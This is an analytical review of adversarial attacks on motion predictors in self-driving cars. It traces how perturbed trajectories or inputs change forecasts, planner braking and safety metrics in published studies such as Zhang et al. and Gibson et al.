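# Testing whether attacks on motion prediction cause dangerous driving

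## What a planner receives from a motion predictor, and how error and harm are measured

Many self-driving systems split the work of driving among modules. Perception detects and tracks nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. A motion predictor forecasts where they will be over the next few seconds, and a planner uses the forecasts to choose the car's own path and speed. A controller then turns that choice into steering and braking. Researchers call the car that carries the system the ego vehicle. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) published what they present as the first attack on the predictor. In this attack, small changes in how a neighbouring car moves make the ego vehicle's forecast of that car much worse. Other attacks have followed. A worse forecast does not always lead to worse driving, because it affects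 the ego vehicle's motion only through the planner's choices.

Some newer systems train a single network to go from sensor data to driving. But modular systems remain popular because engineers can interpret and validate their parts more easily, according to *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025). The attacks discussed here target modular systems.

### One planning cycle

Suppose a car is in the next lane, a little ahead of the ego vehicle. The perception system represents it as a track, a series of positions at fixed intervals, usually with speed and heading. The predictor takes the last few seconds of that track and the tracks of nearby road users. Most recent models also take a map of the lanes and the state of the traffic lights.

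The amount of history given to predictors varies widely. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge provides 1 second of history for predicting the next 8 seconds. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues), a widely used set of recorded traffic scenes, provides 5 seconds for predicting the next 6. Zhang and colleagues used 2 to 3 seconds of history, which on one of their datasets meant four recorded positions per car. An attacker who can shift those four positions can alter all the predictor's data on that car's past movement.

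A motion predictor outputs one or more possible paths for each road user. If a neighbouring car might stay in its lane or cut in, the predictor can return both paths, with probabilities of, say, 0.7 and 0.3. Each path is called a mode, and predictors commonly return six modes per road user.

The planner then solves an optimisation problem. In the form that Bouzidi and colleagues give, it looks for the sequence of control inputs $u_k$ that minimises

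$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} J_k(z_k,u_k) + J_N(z_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_{k+1}=f(z_k,u_k),$$

where $z_k$ is the ego vehicle's state at step $k$, $f$ is a simple model of how the car moves, and the costs $J$ penalise things like slow progress and jerky steering. Further constraints keep the car within its physical limits and clear of other road users. The predicted paths enter here, as regions to stay out of or as costs for coming close. It follows that a forecast error can change the driving only if it changes which ego paths are open or how much they cost. If the wrong path never comes near anywhere the ego vehicle might sensibly go, the plan stays the same however large the error is. Planners also differ in what they take from the predictor: some use only the most probable mode, while others prepare for several.

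The car carries out the first moments of the plan, and then the cycle of prediction and planning repeats. In the simulations by Bouzidi and colleagues, this happens every 0.1 seconds, so one wrong forecast controls the car for only that long. Braking at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds slows the car by 0.3 m/s, which a passenger would barely notice. An error generally has to last through many cycles to do harm, so Zhang and colleagues included a version of their attack that maximises the total error over several consecutive forecasts.

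### Displacement error and miss rate

Let $s_t$ be the true position of a road user at future step $t$, and $p_t$ the predicted one, with $T$ steps in the forecast. The two standard errors, both in metres, are the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE):

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t-s_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert p_T-s_T\rVert .$$

When the predictor returns $K$ paths $p^1,\dots,p^K$, benchmarks usually score only the best of them:

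$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p^k_t-s_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_K=\min_{k}\lVert p^k_T-s_T\rVert .$$

The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best path ends too far from the truth. With $N$ cases and the 2 m limit that Wilson and colleagues use,

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\mathrm{minFDE}_K^{(n)}>2\text{ m}\right],$$

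where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

A three-step forecast with errors of 0.5, 1 and 3 m has an ADE of 4.5 / 3 = 1.5 m and an FDE of 3 m, and it counts as a miss at a 2 m limit. If the predictor adds a second path with errors of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1 m, the minADE drops to 0.8 m, the minFDE drops to 1.1 m, and the forecast no longer counts as a miss. But if the second path has a probability of only 0.1, a planner that uses only the most probable path still receives the first one, with its final error of 3 m, even though the benchmark scores have improved.

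The number of predicted paths scored, $K$, can change the measured error substantially. Wilson and colleagues tested a predictor called WIMP on data they had selected for difficult scenes. When they scored one path, its final error was 7.71 m and its miss rate was 0.84. When they scored the best of six paths on the same data, the final error was 2.90 m and the miss rate was 0.42. Anyone reading that an attack doubled the prediction error therefore needs to know which $K$ was used and how many predicted paths the planner would have used.

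Waymo's miss rate uses separate limits along and across the road user's direction of travel, and halves them for anything moving slower than 1.4 m/s, so it is not comparable with miss rates based on a flat 2 m limit. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a planner benchmark with 1,282 hours of recorded driving. In nuPlan, ADE, FDE and miss rate compare the ego vehicle's own plan with the path that a human driver took, so a planner's FDE measures something different from a predictor's.

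Displacement error also doesn't measure direction. A forecast that puts the neighbouring car 3 m too far forward in its own lane has an FDE of 3 m and may not change the ego vehicle's choices. A forecast that puts the car 3 m too far towards the ego vehicle's lane has the same FDE. But lanes in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used are about 3.7 m wide, so this error puts the car's centre within a metre of the middle of the ego vehicle's lane. It is a false threat, a wrong prediction that another road user will enter the ego vehicle's path. A missed threat is the opposite error, in which the car cuts in but the forecast keeps it in its lane. Later metrics are meant to weight errors by their effect on the plan.

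### Measures of harm

Harm has to come from the ego vehicle's movement, and the usual measures run from uncomfortable to catastrophic.

Deceleration is the simplest measure. In *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li (2026) count a hard-braking event when a car slows at more than 3 m/s², and they interpret it as an evasive manoeuvre. A car at 50 km/h that brakes steadily at that rate stops in between four and five seconds. In the underlying research, *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) found that road segments in California and Virginia with more hard braking also have higher crash rates, after adjusting for factors such as road type and ramps. This finding compares road segments, so it does not give the chance that a single hard brake ends in a crash.

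Other sources use different thresholds for hard braking. The AAA Foundation's *Predictors of Rapid Deceleration Events Among Older Drivers* notes that two earlier studies of older drivers used different thresholds, the lower being 0.35 g, or about 3.4 m/s². The nuPlan documentation (2023) sets its comfort limit at 4.05 m/s², a value taken from recordings of expert driving. A stop at 3.5 m/s² is therefore a hard brake by Google's definition but comfortable by nuPlan's, so a count of hard brakes is difficult to interpret unless the threshold is given.

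Time to collision is the time until the ego vehicle and another road user would collide if both kept their present speed and heading. If the ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 4 seconds. With a gap of 4 m, it is 0.8 seconds. nuPlan projects both vehicles up to 3 seconds ahead and fails a run on this measure if the time to collision is 0.95 seconds or less.

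The same documentation defines leaving the road as any corner of the ego vehicle lying more than 0.3 m outside the mapped drivable area. A collision is an overlap between the rectangles that represent the ego vehicle and another object. It is at-fault if the ego vehicle hits something stationary, hits a moving road user with its front bumper, or makes side contact while not fully inside one lane. It is not at-fault if another vehicle runs into the back of the ego vehicle or hits it while it is standing still.

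An attack that creates a false threat can make the ego vehicle brake hard for no reason, and the driver behind may fail to stop. Under these definitions, the resulting crash does not count toward the at-fault collision rate. Time to collision would not reveal the danger either, because nuPlan does not compute it for a vehicle closing in from behind in the same lane. A tester looking for this kind of harm has to count all collisions by type and record the ego vehicle's deceleration separately.

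Combined scores can hide it too. In nuPlan, an at-fault collision with a vehicle or a person sets a run's score to zero. Otherwise most of the score is a weighted average, in which Karnchanachari and colleagues give time to collision and progress a weight of 5 each, speed-limit compliance 4 and comfort 2. A run that is perfect except for one violent, needless brake loses only the comfort part and still scores 14/16, or 0.875. The later benchmark *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds a success rate, the share of runs that score above zero, and this run would count as a success. Its stricter "all-core pass rate" requires every core measure, including comfort, to exceed 0.5, so this run would fail.

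### What the attacker changes and knows

In the usual setting, the attacker controls one car near the ego vehicle and drives it along a slightly altered path. The ego vehicle's sensors work correctly and the recorded history is true, but the predictor gives a bad forecast from it. To keep the alteration slight, Zhang and colleagues allowed no position to move by more than 1 m, and kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. With these limits, a car that starts in the middle of its lane stays in it, and a real vehicle could follow the path. They altered the paths in software, on 100 recorded scenes from each of three datasets.

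The attacker's other route is to tamper with sensing. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, includes changes to perception inputs among the ways to attack a trajectory planner, alongside attacks on prediction models and on planning algorithms. In this case the neighbouring car moves normally, but the ego vehicle's record of it is wrong. Checking that a driven path is realistic means checking that a car can follow it. When the error comes from sensing, the check is whether tampering with the sensors could produce that particular error after the tracking software has filtered the data.

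Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the predictor's parameters and can calculate how each small shift in a past position would change the forecast. A black-box attacker can only submit position histories and see the resulting forecasts, so it has to search by trial and error. Some black-box methods are score-based and use the numerical size of the error after each trial. Decision-based methods need only a yes or no on whether the attack worked. *DTP-Attack* (2026) is decision-based and classes the earlier attacks on trajectory prediction as score-based. A successful white-box attack is good evidence that the weakness exists, but weaker evidence that an outsider could find it. Even a black-box attacker needs some way to query the predictor or one very like it.

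### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test scores an output that has no effect on what happens next. Testing a predictor this way means comparing its forecast with the recorded future. An open-loop planner test scores either one plan that is never revised or a series of plans made while the simulated ego vehicle keeps following the human driver's recorded path. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle follows its planner's output, and the planner replans from the resulting situation.

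Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested a learned planner, UrbanDriver, and a rule-based one that follows its lane and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. In open loop, UrbanDriver scored 0.90 and the rule-based planner 0.30. In closed loop, with the same recorded traffic around them, they scored 0.68 and 0.73. Open-loop scores reward matching a human's path for a few seconds, and the planner that did this better drove slightly worse. An open-loop test of an attack can show that one bad forecast produces a bad plan, but not whether later forecasts would have corrected the plan in time.

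A closed-loop test also needs other traffic. Replayed traffic repeats its recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. Bouzidi and colleagues chose it for comparing predictors because it keeps conditions identical between runs. However, it can become unrealistic once the ego vehicle departs from the recording. If the ego vehicle brakes where the human driver did not, the recorded car behind keeps coming and drives into it, although a real driver might have stopped.

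In nuPlan's reactive traffic, each simulated car follows the centre of its lane and sets its speed by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula based on the gap to the vehicle in front. Karnchanachari and colleagues say this reduces false collisions. However, pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded movements, and the formula does not naturally cover merging, so the developers added a workaround. The choice of traffic model can change results noticeably. In *CaRL* (2025), a learned planner called Diffusion Planner scores 90 out of 100 in replayed traffic and 83 in reactive traffic, with no attacker present. If the traffic model also changed between a normal run and an attacked one, a drop of that size would be little evidence that the attack caused it.

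The 3 m error from the worked example could occur in any of these tests. An error along the neighbouring car's lane may not change how the ego vehicle drives, while a sideways error may make it slow slightly or brake at 6 m/s², depending on the gap, the speed, the planner and the number of cycles the error lasts.

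## Following one wrong prediction to a braking command

How hard the ego vehicle brakes for a predicted conflict depends mostly on its speed and on how far ahead the conflict lies. Suppose the forecast shows a neighbouring car crossing the ego vehicle's lane, and the planner chooses to stop short of the crossing point. At speed $v$, with distance $d$ left, the steady deceleration required is

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}.$$

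A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) must brake at 3.75 m/s² to stop in 30 m and at 9.4 m/s² to stop in 12 m. Texas road-design guidance (TxDOT's *Stopping Sight Distance*) assumes braking at about 3.4 m/s², a rate that roughly 90% of drivers exceed and that still lets them steer on a wet road. The 30 m stop is therefore firm but ordinary, though it counts as hard braking under the 3 m/s² threshold that Arora and Li use. The 12 m stop is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road.

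A forecast error affects braking by creating a crossing point where there is none, moving one closer, or hiding a real one until $d$ is small. The formula doesn't include displacement error, so two forecasts with the same ADE could lead to different braking if one puts the crossing point at 30 m and the other at 12 m.

### How often the attack moved a forecast by half a lane

Zhang and colleagues attacked three predictors, FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, using recorded traffic from the city datasets Apolloscape and nuScenes and the highway dataset NGSIM. When Trajectron++ returned several paths, they kept only the most probable one. They limited position shifts to 1 m, which is the room a 1.7 m wide car has on each side when centred in its lane.

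The simplest version of the attack targets a single forecast. Averaged over all combinations of predictor and dataset, it raised average displacement error (ADE) by 167% and final displacement error (FDE) by 150%. Other versions pushed the forecast in a chosen direction, producing average deviations of 2.03 m sideways and 3.84 m along the road.

To connect these errors to driving, Zhang and colleagues set a threshold of 1.85 m, half the width of a lane. Deviation tends to grow towards the end of a forecast, so if the average exceeds half a lane, the last predicted position is probably in a different lane. In their tests, 62.2% of single-forecast attacks exceeded the threshold, and they describe these attacks as likely to have real-world impact. But they based this judgement on a few case studies and did not count how many plans changed. The threshold also makes more sense for sideways errors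 than for errors along the lane, which the 62.2% appears to include.

Fewer attacks cause a sideways deviation of more than 1.85 m when the error has to last. On the Apolloscape data, 53.6% of attacks on a single forecast passed that threshold. When one altered path had to mislead every forecast over three seconds, only 22% did, and the average sideways deviation fell from 2.49 m to 0.95 m. Apolloscape records two positions per second, so the longer attack covers six forecasts. Their histories overlap, and a shift that makes one forecast worse may make the next more accurate. Because an error usually has to persist to do harm, the 22% is a better guide to driving risk than the 62.2% given in the paper's introduction.

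### A fake lane change

Zhang and colleagues examined three scenes in detail, all using GRIP++ on Apolloscape data and the three-second attack. In one, another car drives alongside the ego vehicle and stays in its lane. Without the attack, the forecast is 0.18 m too far left, toward the ego vehicle. The attack, which could shift positions by at most 0.5 m in this scene, raises the average leftward deviation to 1.27 m. In the first three forecasts, the predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's path, creating a false threat.

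The researchers then applied the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. Under those rules, the ego vehicle would try to stop short of the crossing point, which would take a deceleration of 12 m/s². That is above the maximum for normal driving in Apollo's settings and more than 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, which ordinary tyres can't deliver. The figure is best read as a measure of how late the false threat appeared. A real car would brake as hard as it could and might roll past the crossing point, where it would hit nothing, but a vehicle following it could run into it.

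The false threat lasts for only three forecasts, or a little over a second, but one second of braking at 9 m/s² cuts the car's speed by 32 km/h.

The deviation of 1.27 m is well under the 1.85 m threshold, so a tester who discarded every attack below the threshold would have missed the one that produced the hardest braking demand in the paper. Such a small deviation probably had this effect because 1.27 m is an average. If the sideways error grows evenly over the six predicted positions, it reaches about 2.2 m at the last one, which is enough to move the centre of a car from the middle of its lane across the line.

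Zhang and colleagues also tried defending the predictor by training it on paths with random shifts added. This reduced the deviation under attack by just over a quarter, from 1.27 m to 0.91 m. The predicted path still crossed the ego vehicle's, but the required deceleration halved to 6 m/s². If the ego vehicle's speed was the same in both calculations, the formula implies that the crossing point was twice as far away. A deceleration of 6 m/s² is still hard braking by any of the usual thresholds.

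### A hidden lane change

In another scene, the attack causes a missed threat. The other car moves into the ego vehicle's lane, and the normal forecast shows it doing so. The attack raises the average deviation to the right, away from the ego vehicle, from 0.61 m to 1.22 m, and the forecasts then show the car going straight on. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack delayed the first forecast to cross the ego vehicle's path by 2.5 seconds.

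According to the Federal Highway Administration, US road-design criteria allow drivers 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and react, while normal reaction times run from about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. The delay caused by the attack would use up all 2.5 seconds before the planner had anything to respond to.

At 15 m/s, the ego vehicle covers 37.5 m during the 2.5-second delay. Suppose it had 49.5 m in which to stop when the warning should have come. Braking at once would require a deceleration of 2.3 m/s². After the delay, it would have only 12 m left and would need to brake at 9.4 m/s².

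A car that cuts in usually keeps moving, though, so the ego vehicle only has to lose the difference in speed. With a closing speed $w$ and a gap $g$, the requirement is $w^2/(2g)$:

| Closing speed | Gap at the normal warning | Braking needed | Gap 2.5 s later | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 35 m | 1.4 m/s² | 10 m | 5 m/s² |
| 2 m/s | 15 m | 0.1 m/s² | 10 m | 0.2 m/s² |

The same late warning turns mild braking into hard braking in the first row but hardly changes the braking in the second. A report of how many seconds an attack hid a lane change therefore also needs to give the closing speed and the gap.

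Missed threats could be especially dangerous when the ego vehicle is changing lanes. Suppose it is about to merge into a gap in the next lane while a car from the lane beyond is moving into the same gap. With a correct forecast, the planner would not merge, because it has to keep clear of the other car's predicted path. But if the forecast wrongly shows that car staying in its lane, the gap looks free and the planner's penalty for slow progress favours merging. By the time the forecast is correct, the ego vehicle may be halfway over the line, with little room to brake and perhaps another car beside it in the lane it is leaving.

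An error in a car's predicted position along the road can have the same effect. Suppose a car in the target lane is 25 m behind the ego vehicle and 5 m/s faster, but the forecast shows it matching the ego vehicle's speed. After four seconds, the real gap is 5 m instead of the predicted 25 m. None of the three scenes Zhang and colleagues tested includes a merge like this, so the danger is inferred from how planners use forecasts.

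False and missed threats also need different checks. A false threat can cause harm with no real conflict ahead if another vehicle is following closely. A missed threat causes harm only if a real car enters the ego vehicle's path, so the attacker's car must still be able to make that move after driving the altered approach. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, point out that the car may not be able to when an attack alters only past positions. They give the example of a driver who wants to hide a plan to turn left across the ego vehicle's path. If the altered approach leaves the car unable to turn, a forecast that it won't turn is correct, but the attack still scores a large error because the forecast is compared with a turn that can't happen. Zhang and colleagues guard against part of this problem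 by checking speed and acceleration where the altered path joins the recorded one.

### Fake braking by the car in front

In the remaining scene, the other car drives about 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle at an almost constant speed. Small changes in its speed increase the forecasts' average deviation towards the rear from 0.22 m to 2.99 m, so the forecasts show it braking. In one forecast, the predicted path is half its normal length, and Apollo's planning logic slows the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues give no deceleration for this scene, but they write that the result could be a drop in speed, a hard brake or a collision, depending on the distance between the cars.

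A rough calculation suggests that a drop in speed is the most likely of these at a 10 m gap. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, the car in front should cover 30 m over a three-second forecast, but the false forecast gives it 15 m. If it covered only 15 m because it braked steadily, it would stop just as the forecast ends. The ego vehicle would then have 10 + 15 = 25 m to stop, which requires braking at 2 m/s². At 15 m/s, the same reasoning gives 3.5 m/s². A planner that keeps a safety margin would brake somewhat harder, but still far below 12 m/s².

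If those assumed speeds are roughly right, the scene with the largest deviation needs the gentler braking. Its 2.99 m error along the road leads to a moderate slowdown, while a 1.27 m sideways error leads to an emergency stop because it puts a car in space the planner had treated as empty.

### Calculated braking and the Apollo simulation

Zhang and colleagues calculated the braking in all three scenes from recorded traffic. They compared each forecast with the ego vehicle's future path and used Apollo's planning logic to work out what the car would do. The 12 and 6 m/s² are the decelerations the plan would require. The 2.5 seconds is the time between the first forecast to cross the ego vehicle's path with the attack and the first to cross it without the attack. The rear-end collisions they mention are possible consequences and did not occur in a test.

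They also ran one test of a complete driving system, Baidu Apollo 6.0, in the LGSVL driving simulator. Apollo has its own predictor, which reads two seconds of history at ten positions per second. The attacking car drove an altered path, Apollo predicted a lane change that wasn't happening, and the Apollo vehicle braked. This is the best evidence in the paper for the whole chain from altered path to braking, because a complete driving system responded in simulation. The paper calls the response "a brake", while the project page, *Prediction-ADV* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), calls it a hard brake. Neither gives a deceleration, so the 12 m/s² figure can't be attributed to Apollo's braking in the simulator.

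*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a later survey with the same first author, reports that published attacks on predictors succeed in isolated frames but that researchers have not properly analysed whether the effect can last. It credits another team with the first physical demonstration. That team placed objects around a parked car, which disturbed the victim's laser-based detection of it. The victim's forecasts went wrong, and it braked hard to yield to the parked car. That attack works through sensing, so it doesn't show that a driver could reproduce the altered paths in the three scenes.

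### Whether a car could drive the altered paths

Shifting one position by 1 m can require a large change in the car's acceleration. When positions are half a second apart, three successive positions imply an acceleration of $(p_1-2p_2+p_3)/0.5^2$, so moving only the middle one by 1 m changes the acceleration by 8 m/s².

Zhang and colleagues drew their acceleration limits from their datasets. The limit along the road was 9.9 m/s² for Apolloscape, the source of all three scenes, but only 2.6 m/s² for nuScenes and 1.5 m/s² for NGSIM. An attacking car in the Apolloscape scenes could therefore brake almost as hard as tyres allow and still pass the check. The sideways limit for Apolloscape was much tighter, at 1.9 m/s². The objection that the limit along the road is too loose probably applies most to the fake braking scene, where the attack works through changes in speed.

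Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) re-tested the attack in *AdvDO* and found that between 9% and 14% of its paths, depending on the predictor, turned more tightly than a real car can. They then replaced the attack's limits with realistic ones for vehicles. For the predictor AgentFormer, the original attack raised ADE from 1.83 m to 2.34 m, but the attack with corrected limits raised it to only 1.88 m.

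Cao and colleagues also built an attack that alters the car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions. It kept to the realistic limits and still raised the error to 3.39 m, so the weakness doesn't depend on impossible driving, even if some of the original paths were unrealistic.

In *SA-Attack*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) re-implemented the original attack and found that about 10% of its paths needed accelerations above 6 m/s², which they treat as the usual limit for an ordinary car. About 37% needed between 2.15 and 4.17 m/s². Their own attack never needed more than 1.8 m/s² and produced larger average errors. Both re-tests concern forecasts and paths, so someone would have to rebuild the fake lane change with a path that a car can follow to find out whether the 12 m/s² demand still occurs under realistic limits.

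### A planned stop from 17.6 m/s

In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the numbers that enter the predictor, not the other car's movement. They took a recorded nuScenes scene in which the ego vehicle follows another car, and used Trajectron++ with a simple planner. The planner gets as close to its goal as it can while staying on the road and at least 15 units from the predicted positions of the car in front.

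They altered the map image that Trajectron++ receives along with the position history, raising or lowering each value by the same amount, whichever made the forecast worse. ADE rose from 1.97 m to 26.52 m, and the predicted positions of the car in front bunched together. The planned speed fell from about 17.6 m/s to zero. This error is an extreme case of the false threat described above. It is roughly as large as the error from treating a moving car as parked. At 17.6 m/s, a three-second forecast that left the car standing still would be wrong by about 31 m on average.

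The perturbation was far too large to be realistic as an altered map. Gibson and colleagues give the range of the image values as 1 unit, but the attack changed each value by 20. They did not clip the results, so the altered values lay far outside the range of a map image, and a simple range check would reject them. An attacker would need to be able to write arbitrary numbers into the predictor's input.

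The same paper describes a smaller change, of 0.025 per value, as undetectable. In one example, this change raised the error of Trajectron++ from 1.34 m to 4.79 m, but the planning test used the change of 20, which is 800 times larger. Attacks through the map are plausible in themselves. Zheng (2023), in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map Based Attacks*, reports that minor map changes significantly degraded the forecasts of four predictors. But that finding is about prediction error, so it isn't evidence for the planned stop.

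Gibson and colleagues produced the same stop more believably, by setting the most recent velocity of the car in front to zero. Trajectron++ starts its forecast from the latest position and velocity, so one wrong reading can make the whole forecast wrong. A sensor fault or a tampered message could plausibly produce a zero. However, the recorded positions would still show the car moving at speed, and a tracking system that compared the two could detect the contradiction.

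The planner also exaggerates the result. It limits how far the car can move in one step but not how quickly it can slow down, so the plan goes from 17.6 m/s to a standstill at once. A real car braking at 9 m/s² would need about 17 m to stop. In the plan made from the altered map, the car is moving again by the fourth step. The result comes from a single plan, so it can't show whether the planner would have released the brakes after the next forecast. A fairer test would use the 0.025 change, a planner with a realistic braking limit, and enough planning cycles to measure how much speed the car loses.

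## Checking whether prediction error tracks driving quality

Attack papers usually report how much ADE rose, but the effect on driving depends on how closely ADE tracks driving quality. Several groups have measured this relationship using predictors that weren't under attack. Their results appear to conflict. In some experiments, a more accurate predictor doesn't improve the car's driving, but in a large Waymo study, prediction and driving improve together.

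### Error on recordings and error while driving

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight predictors in SUMMIT, a simulator whose road users react to the ego vehicle. The predictors ranged from a constant-velocity rule, which extends each road user's current motion in a straight line, to neural networks that use map data. Each supplied forecasts to two planners, RVO and DESPOT. RVO picks a speed that avoids the forecast positions over a short time window and keeps no information between steps. DESPOT, the more sophisticated planner, samples many ways the scene could unfold and allows for uncertainty and other drivers' reactions.

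The driving score averages the share of time the ego vehicle spent within 1 m of another road user, its mean speed, and its jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). The researchers measured near misses because DESPOT rarely caused collisions, so the study is more about close passes and smoothness than crashes.

Tran and colleagues first measured ADE in the usual way, on recorded scenes. This ADE had no significant correlation with the driving score for either planner. The recordings came from the same simulator, so a difference between real and simulated traffic can't explain the result. With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better with predictors that had larger errors, but the researchers dismiss this pattern as statistically unsupported. They then measured the error of the forecasts made while the car was driving, and this error correlated much more strongly with the driving score.

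A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect link, with every increase in error making the driving worse. Judging from the published figures, the correlation moved from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO, and from about +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. With eight predictors, a correlation must reach about 0.71 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The DESPOT correlation is still too weak to reach that threshold, and Tran and colleagues call it unsatisfactory.

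Their explanation is that the ego vehicle's own actions change the scenes its predictor has to forecast. Suppose a predictor forecasts too many cut-ins. The ego vehicle brakes and drops back, which opens a gap, and the neighbouring driver may then actually move into it. A recording contains only the scenes that followed from the recorded driver's actions, so it can't show how well the predictor forecasts the scenes that its own forecasts lead to.

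Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the mismatch with RVO, and 70% with DESPOT, to this feedback. These percentages aren't shares of a whole. With RVO, measuring error while driving improved the correlation by 0.77 and scoring the best of several predicted paths improved it by 0.70, which together exceed the total mismatch.

A predictor's computing time also affects driving quality. When the simulator ran in real time with the DESPOT planner, the constant-velocity rule, which needs a millisecond, scored 0.753, and HiVT, a neural network that needs 24 milliseconds, scored 0.616. With thirty times as long to plan, the rule scored 0.761 and HiVT 0.753. A comparison between predictors therefore reflects speed as well as accuracy. Comparing one predictor with and without the attack mostly avoids this problem, because an attack on the forecast doesn't normally slow the predictor.

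### The same predictors with two planners

Bouzidi and colleagues chose 50 nuPlan scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user would reach the same point within three seconds of each other. They tested three learned predictors, a smaller version of each, a kinematic predictor and an oracle that is given the true future. The kinematic predictor assumes constant velocity, and a six-path version adds gentle turns, acceleration and braking.

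Each predictor was paired with two MPC planners. One uses only the most probable path for each road user, and the other, a contingency planner, prepares a separate continuation for each predicted future. In the table, error is minADE over six paths, measured during the simulation, and collisions include only at-fault collisions in 50 scenes.

| Predictor | Error (m) | Single-future planner: score | Collisions | Contingency planner: score | Collisions |
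|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0.746 | 6 | 0.881 | 1 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 0.697 | 6 | 0.818 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 0.697 | 8 | 0.850 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 0.654 | 7 | 0.837 | 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 | 0.693 | 5 | 0.836 | 2 |
| AutoBot | 1.07 | 0.585 | 7 | 0.790 | 4 |
| AutoBot-Mini | 1.18 | 0.580 | 7 | 0.805 | 2 |
| Kinematic | 2.93 (one path), 1.52 (six) | 0.697 | 9 | 0.748 | 2 |

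The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of learned predictor. Every predictor scored higher with the contingency planner. That planner also drove more slowly, averaging 7.9 to 8.6 m/s against 8.9 to 9.6 m/s, and with slightly more jerk. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the planner's ability to use several predicted futures. That can't be the whole reason, because the oracle supplies only one future and its score still rose from 0.746 to 0.881.

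The single-future planner still caused collisions in six scenes when given perfect forecasts, so those collisions can't be due to prediction error. If a tester saw six collisions under attack, the attack might not have caused any of them.

With the single-future planner, the kinematic predictor got the same score as MTR, although its prediction error was about three times as large. But it had the most collisions, nine compared with MTR's six, so the score didn't fully reflect safety. With the contingency planner, the kinematic predictor had the lowest score, so better predictions seem to help only when the planner can use them.

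The smaller models drove about as well as the full-sized ones. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, and with the contingency planner it had the best score of any learned predictor. Bouzidi and colleagues suspect that large models overfit to the benchmarks. However, MTR-Mini's lead over MTR is only 0.032, and a single scene zeroed by an at-fault collision can lower the score by 0.02. In these results, a few centimetres of extra prediction accuracy made no visible difference to driving quality.

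The traffic was replayed, so the feedback that Tran and colleagues describe can explain little of the mismatch in these tests. Bouzidi and colleagues also measured error during the simulation, but ranking the predictors by that error still didn't match ranking them by how well the car drove. Wayformer had the lowest error of the learned predictors, but MTR-Mini scored higher with both planners. Measuring error while the car drives is better than measuring it on recordings, but testers still need to measure the driving itself.

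### Where larger errors start to matter

Bouzidi and colleagues also compared each run with the oracle's run in the same scene. The contingency planner's score did not drop much until the average error reached about 1.3 m. An attack could still be dangerous below that level, because the figure is an average and an attack may target only one car. If ten road users each have an error of 0.94 m and an attack raises one car's error by 167%, the average increase that Zhang and colleagues reported, that car's error becomes 2.5 m, but the average over all ten rises only to 1.1 m.

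Much larger errors can be very harmful. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, ran a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed through 1,118 nuPlan scenes with replayed traffic. It scored 92.8 out of 100 with constant-velocity forecasts and 93.8 with perfect ones, but only 41.1 when they blanked out the forecasts. Most of these scenes require little more than following a lane, which helps explain why constant-velocity forecasts did nearly as well as perfect ones.

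This suggests that driving quality barely changes over the range of errors that ordinary predictors make, but drops sharply past some threshold beyond that range. A comparison of good predictors covers only the range where quality barely changes. An attack may push a forecast's error past the threshold, which will depend on the scene and the planner.

More accurate forecasts can even make driving worse. DTPP, a planner with its own learned predictor, scored 64.5 with its usual forecasts and 53.7 with perfect ones. Distelzweig and colleagues do not attribute the results to particular parts of each planner. DTPP's learned way of ranking plans may work best with forecasts that have the same flaws as those it was trained on.

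### Forecasts that keep changing

Benchmarks usually score one forecast per scene, so they don't show whether successive forecasts agree. If the forecasts disagree, the planner may misread what a neighbour intends and drive erratically or too cautiously, according to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025). Bouzidi and colleagues measured the disagreement as

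$$TC=\frac{\lVert \hat{x}_{t|N}-\hat{x}_{t+1|N-1}\rVert}{v_t},$$

where $\hat{x}_{t|N}$ is the end point of the forecast made at step $t$, $\hat{x}_{t+1|N-1}$ is where the next forecast puts the road user at that same moment, and $v_t$ is the road user's speed. A jump of 3 m for a car travelling at 10 m/s gives 0.3. Lower values mean steadier forecasts, and slow road users weigh heavily because of the division by speed.

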